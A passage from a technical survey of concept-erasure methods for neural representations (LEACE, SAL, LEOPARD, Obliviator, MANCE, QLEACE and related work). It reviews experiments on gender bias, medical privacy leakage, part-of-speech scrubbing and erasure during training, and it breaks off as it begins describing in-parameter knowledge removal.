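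The slant makes no difference to some uses. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a new linear classifier trained without regularization makes the same predictions on either output. In the example, (x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂) contain the same information, so a new classifier can adjust its weights to either. The choice of projection matters when the later layers are not retrained, as is usual for a large language model, or when the new classifier is regularized.

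Holstege and colleagues tested the frozen case on the last layer of three Llama models. For prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", they measured how the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word depended on two scores for the profession. The stereotype score separates plumbers from nurses, and the factual score separates waiters from waitresses. They erased the stereotype score and aimed to preserve the effect of the factual score. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, one unit of the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.6 before erasure, by 0.85 after LEACE and by 0.80 after SAL, where 1 would mean no effect. The factor for the factual score fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE and to 5.9 with SAL.

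LEACE did worse in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, where the factual factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 (SAL lowered it to 3.5). A small mean squared change does not guarantee that useful information is kept, because the formula does not take the task into account. Holstege and colleagues propose a variant that also preserves the covariance between the representation and a chosen task label. It kept the factual factor at 13.4 in Llama 3, but in the smaller Llama 2 it raised the factor to 24.3, well above the original. They found that the variant sometimes fails in middle layers.

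Oblique projections can lengthen a vector, as when LEACE sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) in the example. In early experiments that applied LEACE to every layer, representations in some models grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. *LEACE* addresses this by taking a weighted average of the oblique and orthogonal projections. Both satisfy PC = 0, so the average does too.

### Using the label at run time

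LEACE needs labels only to estimate the means and covariances. After that it can edit inputs whose labels nobody knows. If the label of every input is available, a smaller edit is possible:

r(x, z) = x − C V_z⁺ (z − E[z])

where V_z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the covariance matrix of the labels. This is the residual from a least-squares regression of x on z, shifted so that the mean stays the same. With class labels, the edit subtracts from each representation the mean of its class and adds the overall mean.

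For a concept with two values, the mean squared change under ordinary LEACE is 1/R² times the change under the run-time version, which uses labels. Here R² is the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on x explains, so the ratio is larger for weakly encoded concepts. In the worked example, x₁ − x₂ gives z exactly, so R² is 1 and the two edits coincide. If x explained only a quarter of the variance, the mean squared change under ordinary LEACE would be four times that under the run-time version.

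### How much the edit deletes

LEACE deletes as many directions as the rank of C, which is at most one less than the number of classes. To erase gender recorded as two values, it deletes one direction. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance afterward.

However, the rank depends on which covariances are zero, not on how large the others are. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, construct a case where exact erasure deletes the entire representation. The representation consists of four independent factors, and the "concept" is a list of four numbers, each tracking one of the factors. Two of the factors have a correlation of only 0.3 with their counterparts, but C has full rank, so the only matrix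 with PC = 0 is P = 0. They avoid this by deleting only directions whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, which gives up guardedness. Erasing a concept with a few classes can't delete all of a representation with hundreds of dimensions, but erasing a long list of attributes might.

In practice, LEACE estimates C, V and μ from a sample. He et al. point out that guardedness then holds on that sample but not necessarily on new data. The formula ensures that a linear classifier fails on the sample used to fit LEACE, so the erasure has to be tested on other examples.

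The calculation needs little memory, because a program can add up the means and covariances batch by batch without storing the representations. Researchers have also applied LEACE to concepts far removed from gender. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used it to remove the source or language of documents from their representations, and documents that had formed separate clusters then formed a single cluster. The benefit was greatest where source or language had been a dominant direction of variation.

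*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, still treats LEACE as the state of the art in concept erasure. It measures a concept's effect as the change in the model's predictions after erasure. It uses LEACE only where a label of 0 means that something, such as a symptom, is absent, on the grounds that the method assumes this. The theorem does not assume this and treats all classes alike. But erasure gives every class the same mean representation, which is the mean of the whole dataset and so a mixture of the classes. Erasing a symptom therefore does not turn a patient's representation into that of someone without the symptom, and the change in predictions does not exactly measure the effect of having it.

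### The biographies experiment

The main fairness experiment in *LEACE* uses a dataset of nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, labeled with the subject's gender and profession. BERT turns each biography into one representation, computed at a marker in front of the text. The experiment erases gender from these representations in the last layer, then tests linear classifiers for gender and for profession.

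In the earlier RLACE experiments, a linear classifier identified gender from such representations 99.3% of the time. LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. No other method in the comparison did this, though RLACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

Erasure slightly reduced the profession classifier's accuracy, from 79.3% to 77.3%, but reduced its bias much more. The true-positive gap for a profession is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies people in that profession. The root mean square of this gap over all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in each profession also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392.

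These figures are for the classifier before refitting. Training a new profession classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. This undid most of the improvement in fairness, even though the representations still satisfied linear guardedness for gender on the data used to fit LEACE.

The likely reason is that guardedness is a statement about everyone in the dataset, while the gap compares men and women within one profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had noted when they introduced INLP that a dataset could hide gender as a whole and still reveal it among the nurses. He and colleagues prove that, for a task and a concept with two values each, this is often unavoidable. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. If men and women had the same mean representation within each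 profession, n for nurses and s for surgeons, the overall means would be

women: 0.8n + 0.2s

men: 0.2n + 0.8s

These are equal only if n = s, and then no linear classifier can tell nurses from surgeons better than a constant guess. An eraser that equalizes the overall means must therefore either delete the linear signal for profession or leave a difference between men and women within at least one profession. The original classifier had not been fitted to such differences, but a new one trained only for accuracy can exploit them.

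Earlier papers ran similar experiments on the same biographies, all with refitted classifiers.

| Method | Refitted | Profession accuracy (%) | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 classifiers | yes | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| INLP, 100 directions | yes | 79.1 → 71.9 | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | yes | 79.1 → 78.9 | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| SAL, 2 directions | yes | 80 → 78 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
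| LEACE, 1 direction | no | 79.3 → 77.3 | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, 1 direction | yes | 79.3 → 78.1 | 0.198 → 0.158 |

The setups differ, as the starting gaps show, so only the change within each row means much. With refitting, removing a single direction with RLACE or LEACE reduced the gap by only a fifth to a quarter, while SAL more than halved it. By Holstege and colleagues' theorem, SAL and LEACE would have given the same predictions after refitting if they had deleted the same direction and the classifier had no penalty on its weights. SAL's advantage therefore probably comes from the second direction it deleted or from differences in the setup, and the oblique projection can't be the reason for LEACE's weaker result.

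INLP with 300 classifiers roughly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by almost six points. In that experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on the members of a single, randomly chosen profession, which pushes the method to hide gender within professions as well. A version of LEACE by He and colleagues applies the same idea by equalizing the means of the two groups within each value of the task label. A classifier can then still guess gender from the profession.

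## What linear erasure leaves in the representation

Suppose a representation is a single number. Half of the examples belong to class A and are split equally between −1 and +1. The other half belong to class B and are all 0. Both classes have a mean of 0, so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE changes nothing. But the absolute value still distinguishes the classes, since it is always 1 for class A and 0 for class B.

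The theorem doesn't cover the absolute value because it isn't linear, but a neural network can easily compute it with two ReLU units. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|. Any layer after the edit could therefore recover the class.

### What nonlinear probes recover

Researchers measure such leftover information with probes, separate classifiers trained to predict the concept from the edited representations. The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one or more hidden layers. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained MLPs on three kinds of text representation after applying LEACE. The first row of the table is for the same biographies on which LEACE had reduced linear gender prediction to chance.

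| Representations | Concept | Before erasure (%) | After LEACE (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (BERT) | Gender | 99.4 | 98.6 | 53.5 |
| Words (GloVe) | Male or female association | 100.0 | 96.3 | 50 |
| Tweets (DeepMoji) | African-American or Standard American English | 88.0 | 84.5 | 50 |

Image models give similar results. He and colleagues erased facial attributes from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the attribute higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, and MLPs averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

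### Leakage within groups

He and colleagues also measured LEACE's leakage within groups, using a medical case. A hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung, but it wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. In the 19,237 X-rays they used, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore predict whether the patient had a tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

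After LEACE, the representations still revealed information beyond the diagnosis. When an attacker saw the representations and knew the diagnosis, and He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.771, where chance is 0.5. Even logistic regression reached 0.606. A common check would miss this because it compares 0.886 with the 0.804 reached by an attacker who saw only the representations. The same-diagnosis averages are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests, because about half their weight comes from patients without a collapsed lung, and each test fold contains only 34 such images with a tube.

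LEACE also impaired the permitted use, lowering the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The version that equalizes means within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865, with almost the same leakage as LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis (0.767).

The smaller edit that uses every input's label at run time can even create leakage. Suppose the representation records only a person's profession, 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Male and female nurses have the same value, as do male and female surgeons. The mean is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so with equal numbers of each, the edit subtracts 0.3 from every woman's value and adds 0.3 to every man's. Female nurses are now at 0.7, male nurses at 1.3, female surgeons at −0.3 and male surgeons at 0.3. Both means are 0.5, but each person's value now reveals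 their gender. On the X-rays, this kind of edit raised the MLP attacker's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited representations.

Stronger erasure would not solve the problem. Let E be an edited representation, Z the concept and W a yes-or-no task such as "nurse or not". If E says nothing about Z among people with the same W, then

P(E | Z = 1) − P(E | Z = 0) = β [P(E | W = 1) − P(E | W = 0)]

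where β is the difference in how common W = 1 is between the two groups. Perfect erasure makes the left side zero. If β isn't zero, the bracket must be, and E then contains nothing about the task. So a perfectly erased representation that still helps to pick out nurses must reveal something about gender, either among the nurses or among everyone else.

This can happen even when β is zero. For example, if we toss two fair coins and record only whether they match, the record alone provides no information about the second coin, but anyone who has seen the first coin can use the record to work out the second.

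### Leakage through stacked classifiers

People often feed an erased representation into a classifier for another task, and others see that classifier's output. The output can reveal the concept even to a linear classifier. In the opening example, suppose a softmax classifier sorts texts into three topics with the scores −2x, 1 and 2x. The second topic gets a probability of 0.58 when x is 0 and 0.27 when x is −1 or 1, so a linear classifier given only these probabilities can separate class B from class A with one threshold.

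Ravfogel and colleagues studied this problem under the name log-linear guardedness, which requires that no softmax classifier can predict the concept from the representation. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a binary classifier later applied to such a representation cannot reveal the concept, but a multiclass classifier sometimes can.

### Matching whole distributions

LEACE equalizes the class means. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, tries to equalize the entire distributions, using an orthogonal projection:

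1. Choose how many dimensions to keep.
2. Project the representations and measure how far apart the classes' distributions are.
3. Adjust the projection by gradient descent to reduce that distance, and repeat.
4. Replace the result with the nearest exact orthogonal projection.

The distance in step 2 is the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity of two examples within one class, plus the same average for the other class, minus twice the average similarity across classes. If the similarity of x and y is exp(−(x − y)²/2), the squared distance in the opening example is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, even though the means are equal. With this similarity function, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical.

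A projection can hide a concept only by deleting directions, and LEOPARD had to delete many. When it kept 250 of BERT's 768 dimensions on the biographies, an MLP's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 59.7%, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 70.1%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. These runs applied an orthogonal version of LEACE first. Without that step, an MLP still predicted gender with 88.2% accuracy from 250 dimensions, probably because the distance doesn't explicitly require equal means.

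Saillenfest and Lemberger also report a description length, the number of bits needed to send the gender labels of 100,000 biographies with a probe's help. It rose from 2,700 to 15,700 after LEACE and to around 190,000 after LEOPARD at its strongest. Sending each label as a plain bit would take only 100,000 bits. Values far above that mean the probe made confident wrong predictions, so they are a poor measure of how much more one method erases than another.

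### Obliviator and the choice of probe

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. Its method, Obliviator, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the representation and nonlinear functions of the label. With a suitable choice of functions, the true HSIC is zero only if the representation and the label are statistically independent.

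Each round has two steps. First, the program trains a network to transform the representation so that HSIC with the concept falls while HSIC with the original representation, and with task labels if available, stays high. Second, it considers functions of the network's output that have no covariance with the concept, selects those most closely related to the information worth keeping, and passes their values to the next round. Earlier kernel methods erased the concept linearly in a space of nonlinear features, so another nonlinear function of those features could still recover it.

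Akbari and colleagues tested each result with two families of probes and reported the highest accuracy. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers three times, and a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, under seven settings. Obliviator reduced probe accuracy to chance on the biographies and on two collections of tweets. In the main comparisons, the best competing method left accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. As a further check, they tried random forests and an MLP with five hidden layers, and neither was more accurate than the original probes.

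Akbari and colleagues found that several families of probe were needed when they tested a simpler eraser, a single network trained without the repeated rounds. The MLP probes scored at chance, which would normally count as success, but an SVM predicted the concept correctly about 80% of the time. When they compressed the same representation to fewer dimensions, the MLPs did about as well as the SVM, so the information had been present and the MLPs had failed to learn to extract it. LEOPARD's results come from MLPs alone, so they give only a lower bound on how much of the concept can be recovered.

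### Edits that stay close to natural representations

An edit can produce a representation that no ordinary input would produce, which may damage unrelated information. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to prevent this by restricting the direction of each edit. Their method trains an MLP to predict the concept and computes the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. It then finds the nearest unedited representations and keeps only the part of that direction along which they vary. It moves the representation in the resulting direction by an amount that depends on how far away those neighbors are, and repeats the process many times, training a new MLP every eight rounds.

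The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that removes the largest differences between the classes' covariance matrices. That projection would already remove the class difference in the opening example, where the two classes have equal means but different variances.

Avitan and colleagues compared the methods on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. For each combination, they chose a control task, such as predicting the profession, and allowed its accuracy to fall by at most 3 points. An MLP's accuracy at predicting the erased concept was on average 18.6 points above chance after LEACE, 4.0 points after Obliviator and 0.0 points after MANCE++, which stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 cases. A comparable method without the restriction on direction left the MLP 9.8 points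 above chance. With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ reduced accuracy on gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so in none.

These averages may be optimistic. For the iterative methods, Avitan and colleagues picked the editing round with the test score closest to chance. They measured leakage only with MLPs, the same kind of classifier that MANCE works against, so the failure that Akbari and colleagues observed could also occur here. The comparison with Obliviator is also unclear, because it meets the 3-point limit in 13 of the 39 cases in one table and in all 39 in another.

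MANCE has a practical advantage over Obliviator inside a network because it keeps the number of coordinates unchanged. Obliviator may change that number, and the later layers could then not take its output as input.

### Reconstruction with the concept supplied

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, propose a simpler way to decide what to keep:

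1. An encoder turns the representation x into a new one, z.
2. A decoder receives z together with the concept label c and tries to reconstruct x.
3. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC between z and c.
4. After training, z serves as the erased representation.

Because the decoder receives the concept as an input, z doesn't need to contain it, but z must contain everything else needed to reconstruct x. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is exactly independent of the concept, then z retains as much information about x as any representation independent of the concept can.

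The proof assumes that x comes from two independent sources, the concept and everything else. The biographies violate this assumption because profession is associated with gender. In a simulation, small violations did only a little harm. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches perfect reconstruction or exact independence.

The table compares accuracy on BERT representations of the biographies. Simai and colleagues reported the approximate figures for Obliviator and their own method, and Saillenfest and Lemberger reported the rest. The two groups used different probes, so small differences between one group's figures and the other's mean little.

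| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 250 dimensions | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56 | about 74 |
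| Chance | 53.5 | 33.5 |

With DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model, the new method predicted professions with 76% accuracy, while gender could be predicted about 57% of the time. With a small Llama model, profession accuracy reached 81%, but gender could still be predicted about 63% of the time, well above chance. Simai and colleagues used no profession labels during erasure, yet their method outperformed the labeled version of Obliviator. This suggests that much of the earlier loss in profession accuracy came from the methods used and was not an unavoidable result of hiding gender.

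### The price of perfect erasure

Some loss is unavoidable, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound on it. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the edited representation. The eraser computes Z from X alone, so

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

where I is mutual information, as before. Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second cannot exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. An erased representation can therefore keep at most H(X | A) bits. If it keeps more than that, each additional bit comes with at least one bit of information about the concept.

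Suppose there are eight equally likely words, four associated with men and four with women. Identifying a word takes 3 bits. An eraser can pair each male word with a female one and give both the same output. The output then contains no information about gender and keeps 2 bits, which is the limit. If the probabilities in the two groups do not match, the eraser may not be able to reach the limit. Finding the best pairing is then computationally hard in general, though a fast approximate algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the best result.

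The bound measures how many bits are lost, regardless of their use. Pairing "actor" with "actress" keeps as many bits as pairing it with "nun", but the second output would probably be much less useful to a later classifier. A small minimum loss in bits therefore doesn't guarantee that task accuracy will be preserved.

The derivation also assumes a finite set of possible representations and uses their joint distribution with the concept. That is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary, but with biographies almost every representation is unique, and researchers have to infer the distribution from a sample.

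The paper that introduced LEACE conjectures that erasing a concept against every nonlinear probe is intractable without knowing how the data were generated. For example, each representation might be a number between 0 and 1 whose class depends on whether its sixth decimal digit is odd. A kernel that treats numbers within 0.1 of each other as similar would detect almost nothing, and an MLP would probably fail to learn the rule, but anyone who knew which digit to check could read the class perfectly. Akbari and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that any dependence is smooth. The newer methods do not refute the conjecture, because they were tested only against particular probes, and Simai and colleagues' theorem assumes independence.

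### Whether linear erasure is enough in practice

The same paper defends linear erasure on the grounds that networks represent many features linearly, so removing the linear information removes what a network is most likely to use. Avitan and colleagues' tests on sycophancy support this, because linear erasers had already removed it so thoroughly that MANCE brought no further improvement.

Gender fits this defense less well. The GloVe test is especially hard to reconcile with it, because the test's creators labeled words as male, female or neutral by their position along a single direction. Gender defined this way is about as linear as a concept can be, yet an MLP still distinguished male from female words 96.3% of the time after LEACE. Other parts of the vectors evidently carry the same information in a nonlinear form.

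High probe accuracy does not show that a network uses the information the probe finds. The X-ray experiment gives more direct evidence, because it also examined classifiers trained only to detect collapsed lungs. After LEACE, the linear classifier's score barely predicted which patients had a chest tube (an AUROC of 0.569). The MLP classifier's score reached 0.880, nearly as high as the true diagnosis gives. A couple of hidden layers were enough to recover the association that LEACE had hidden from the linear classifier, without any training on tube labels.

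The defense is therefore strongest at the last layer of a language model, where a linear map turns the representation directly into logits. If the edit is at an earlier layer, later layers can combine the remaining information nonlinearly, as the two ReLU units did to compute the absolute value.

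## Concept erasure across a whole network and during training

If the firm in the hiring example uses LEACE to erase gender at one layer, it can restore the original model exactly by switching the eraser off, because the weights have not changed. The eraser also adds a small dependence on personal data, since its means and covariances are computed from labeled examples.

### Folding the eraser into the weights

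A developer can make the edit permanent. The eraser is an affine map, Px + b, and the next operation in a layer is usually another affine map, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector d. The two combine into one:

W(Px + b) + d = (WP)x + (Wb + d)

The developer can therefore replace W with WP and d with Wb + d, and discard the eraser. As *MidSteer* notes, the edit then adds no computation when the model runs.

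After folding, there is no separate eraser to switch off. P sends c, the difference between the class means, to zero, so WP retains no information about how the layer used to respond to c. But for gender, this removes only one direction out of 4,096 in a model such as LLaMA 7B, and only from the matrices that the developer edits. Earlier layers still compute gender. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a skip connection also carries the unedited representation around each layer to the next one. Further training can rebuild the lost response because x still varies along c, and therefore so does the gradient for the new matrix. Folding in an eraser for gender also doesn't remove other facts in an application, such as the lawsuit.

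### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a concept from one layer at a time can show where a model relies on it. *LEACE* tested this on BERT by erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer and measuring how well the model still filled in missing words. Erasure had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas linear probes predicted parts of speech best at earlier layers.

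To take a concept away from the whole network, the same paper proposes concept scrubbing, which puts an eraser at every layer. INLP deletes too many dimensions for this, and the model's output turns into gibberish. Scrubbing with LEACE works through the layers in order:

1. Run a sample of labeled text up to the first layer and collect the representations.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to them and apply it.
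3. Feed the edited representations through the layer.
4. Fit the next eraser to the output, and continue to the last layer.

It would be simpler to fit all the erasers at once on the unedited model, but that can fail, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Suppose a first layer represents each word by two numbers. The first number, a, is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. The second, b, is 0 for verbs and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for nouns. The next layer computes

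|b| − (a + 1)/2

In the unedited model, the next layer outputs 0 for both nouns and verbs, so an eraser fitted to that output changes nothing. At the first layer, LEACE sets a to 0 and leaves b alone, because b has a mean of 0 in both classes. Since a no longer cancels the signal from b, the next layer now outputs 0.5 for every noun and −0.5 for every verb, which a linear classifier can separate perfectly. An eraser fitted to this edited output would remove the difference.

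Fitting in sequence takes more space or more computation. The program has to keep the whole sample's representations to run the next layer, and these took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments. Recomputing them from the start for each layer saves the space, but computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

### What the part-of-speech results measure

The main scrubbing experiment removed part-of-speech information from seven language models. It used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test the models. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech tags. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, so lower is better. Random erasure deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The last column shows the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

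| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
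| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

A five-letter word and the space before it take six bytes. At 0.69 bits per byte, LLaMA 7B typically gives such a word a probability of about 1 in 18. Scrubbing lowers that probability to about 1 in 1,300 with LEACE and about 1 in 700,000 with SAL.

*LEACE* takes the results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The gap between LEACE and SAL shows that such estimates depend heavily on the eraser. Using SAL alone would have greatly overstated the importance of parts of speech, because SAL doesn't adjust the remaining coordinates as LEACE does, and the frozen layers can't compensate.

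LEACE probably overstates it too. In three of the four Pythia models, the scrubbed model did worse than the predictor that ignores context. That predictor has no information about the surrounding words, including their parts of speech, so a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should beat it. A likely explanation is that the edits add up over the layers until later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. The increase in loss therefore measures how much removing the information harms a network that has already been trained. A network trained without the information might do much better.

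The random control is also weak, because it matches the number of directions LEACE deletes but not their variance. About 17 random directions out of 4,096 contain 0.4% of a representation's variance on average, and the directions that distinguish nouns from verbs probably contain much more. Deleting random directions does the most harm in the smallest model, where the same number of directions makes up a larger share of the representation.

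### Erasing before training

If erasure happens before training, there is no original model to restore. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) removed the linear information about each image's class from three datasets, then trained networks to predict that class. This is a severe test of an eraser, because training rewards the network for using any class information that remains.

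LEACE was expected to affect training because networks tend to learn simple statistics first. Early in training, a network mostly uses differences between the classes' average images. Later it uses differences in how pixels vary together, and then more complicated patterns. LEACE gives all classes the same average image, which removes the differences that networks tend to learn first.

Quirke and Belrose measured the speed of learning by training networks on growing amounts of data, plotting the loss on new images against the amount of data, and taking the area under the curve. A larger area means slower learning. LEACE consistently increased both the area and the final loss, and making the networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons didn't help them overcome this. But the networks still learned the classes. The table gives the areas for CIFAR-10 images after rescaling each pixel to mean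 0 and variance 1.

| Network | Original images | LEACE | Quadratic erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2, a transformer for images | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

For ConvNeXt, the difference between the original and the linearly erased images was no larger than the variation between runs.

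The last column is for QLEACE, a quadratic version of LEACE that gives all classes the same covariance matrix as well as the same mean. No classifier that uses only the coordinates and their pairwise products can then beat a constant guess. QLEACE achieves this with the smallest possible average change, but it needs a separate affine map for each class:

T_i(x) = A_i(x − m_i) + m

Here m_i is the mean of class i, m is the shared mean, and A_i stretches or shrinks the class so that its covariance matches the shared one.

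Because the map depends on the class, it can leave a mark on the image that identifies the class. Quirke and Belrose attribute this to the limited range of pixel values. All the original images lie inside the same box, from 0 to 255 in every coordinate. Each class's map skews this box differently, and a network can learn to recognize the skewed boxes.

A single pixel can show the effect. Suppose there are two equally common classes. In class A, the pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In class B, it is 0.5 three quarters of the time, and otherwise 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both means are 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.25. QLEACE changes both standard deviations to their average, 0.375. Class A's values become 0.125 and 0.875, and class B's become −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25. Before the edit, a 0 or a 1 could come from either class, and the best possible classifier was right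 87.5% of the time. After the edit, the means and variances are equal, as QLEACE guarantees, but the classes have no value in common, so a classifier that learns which class each value belongs to is always right.

Simple networks mostly failed to detect this kind of mark in CIFAR-10, and QLEACE slowed their learning more than LEACE did. ConvNeXt and Swin learned more slowly with QLEACE than with any other eraser for about 16 epochs. They then began to detect the mark, and their loss fell sharply and ended lower than on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. On CIFARNet, another image dataset, QLEACE backfired even with MLPs of two or three layers.

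Quirke and Belrose tried two ways around the problem. The first applies the same projection to every image regardless of class, so it cannot add information about the label, but it removes only part of the quadratic information. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, possibly because it also evened out the variances of the data. The second adjusts the images by gradient descent until the classes' means and covariances nearly match. It slowed learning without backfiring, but it doesn't produce an eraser that can be applied to new images. They consider LEACE reliable for making a feature harder to learn and advise caution with all the quadratic methods.

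### Refitting the eraser during training

Editing the training data once does not control what the network computes from that data. *LEACE* suggests scrubbing the network's own representations throughout training, but leaves open whether gradient descent would train the network to encode the concept nonlinearly despite the constraint.

A fixed eraser may not even prevent linear encoding. In the earlier four-point example, LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which is safe as long as x₂ contains no information about z. If the encoder keeps training and begins to add z to its second output, the same eraser still deletes only the original direction. It then outputs x₂ + z in both positions, so a linear classifier can read z again.

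*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and proposes refitting the eraser during training. In the main experiment, an encoder compresses a photograph of a face into 128 numbers and sends them over a noisy channel. The receiver should be able to tell whether the person is smiling, but not whether they are male or female. Every five epochs, the program fits new erasers to recent representations, one for smiling faces and one for the others.

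They did not test the argument itself, which would require fitting an eraser early, training the encoder further and measuring the leakage. Instead, they compared refitting with an eraser fitted once, after the encoder had finished training. A linear probe identified gender 50.2% of the time with the single late eraser and 53.8% of the time with the refitted one, so the late eraser hid gender slightly better. Refitting helped with the permitted task, detecting smiles, where accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 60.7% for the late eraser. With refitting, the eraser and classifier had adapted to each other during training.

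The privacy results are hard to interpret because so little information about gender leaked even without protection. Someone who knows only whether a person is smiling can guess the person's gender correctly 58.0% of the time. Nonlinear attackers with full access to the representations reached 56.9% without any protection and 54.8% with the new system. The protected representations still reveal whether a person is smiling 86% of the time, and an attacker who saw only the predicted smile reached 57.4%. The attackers with full access therefore missed available information, so their low scores are weak evidence of privacy. When Eid and colleagues turned off every privacy component, including LEACE, the nonlinear attacker's accuracy did not change.

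### From concepts to knowledge in language models

Many methods for controlling language models also work with directions in the representations. A common form of steering, called mean projection, deletes each representation's component along the difference in class means. *MidSteer* showed that mean projection is the same as LEACE when the representations have mean zero and identity covariance.

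Subtracting twice the component reverses the concept instead of erasing it. *MidSteer* derives the version of this that changes representations least, then a one-way version that maps one concept to another. In an image generator, both turned horses into motorcycles, but the reversal also turned motorcycles into horses. On a chat version of Llama 2, the one-way method lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 while barely affecting output on unrelated topics. Ordinary steering at the same strength setting left toxicity at 0.380 and badly damaged output on the unrelated topics. These scores describe the model's output under the edit and are not evidence that the model has lost the knowledge it would need to write toxic text.

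Prompts also pose a problem for erasers designed for classifiers. In *MPSelectTune*, Nag, Das and colleagues (2026) point out that how well a language model predicts a concept depends strongly on the prompt. When they tested a fine-tuning method, accuracy averaged under 60% over 12 types of prompt but reached about 71% with some of them. An eraser fitted to one type of prompt could similarly leave the concept easier to predict with other types, since its guarantee covers only the data it was fitted to.

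### Editing features in the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, try to remove knowledge of a subject, such as Harry Potter or uranium, by editing the weights directly. Their method, PISCES, works on the MLP layers inside a language model. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

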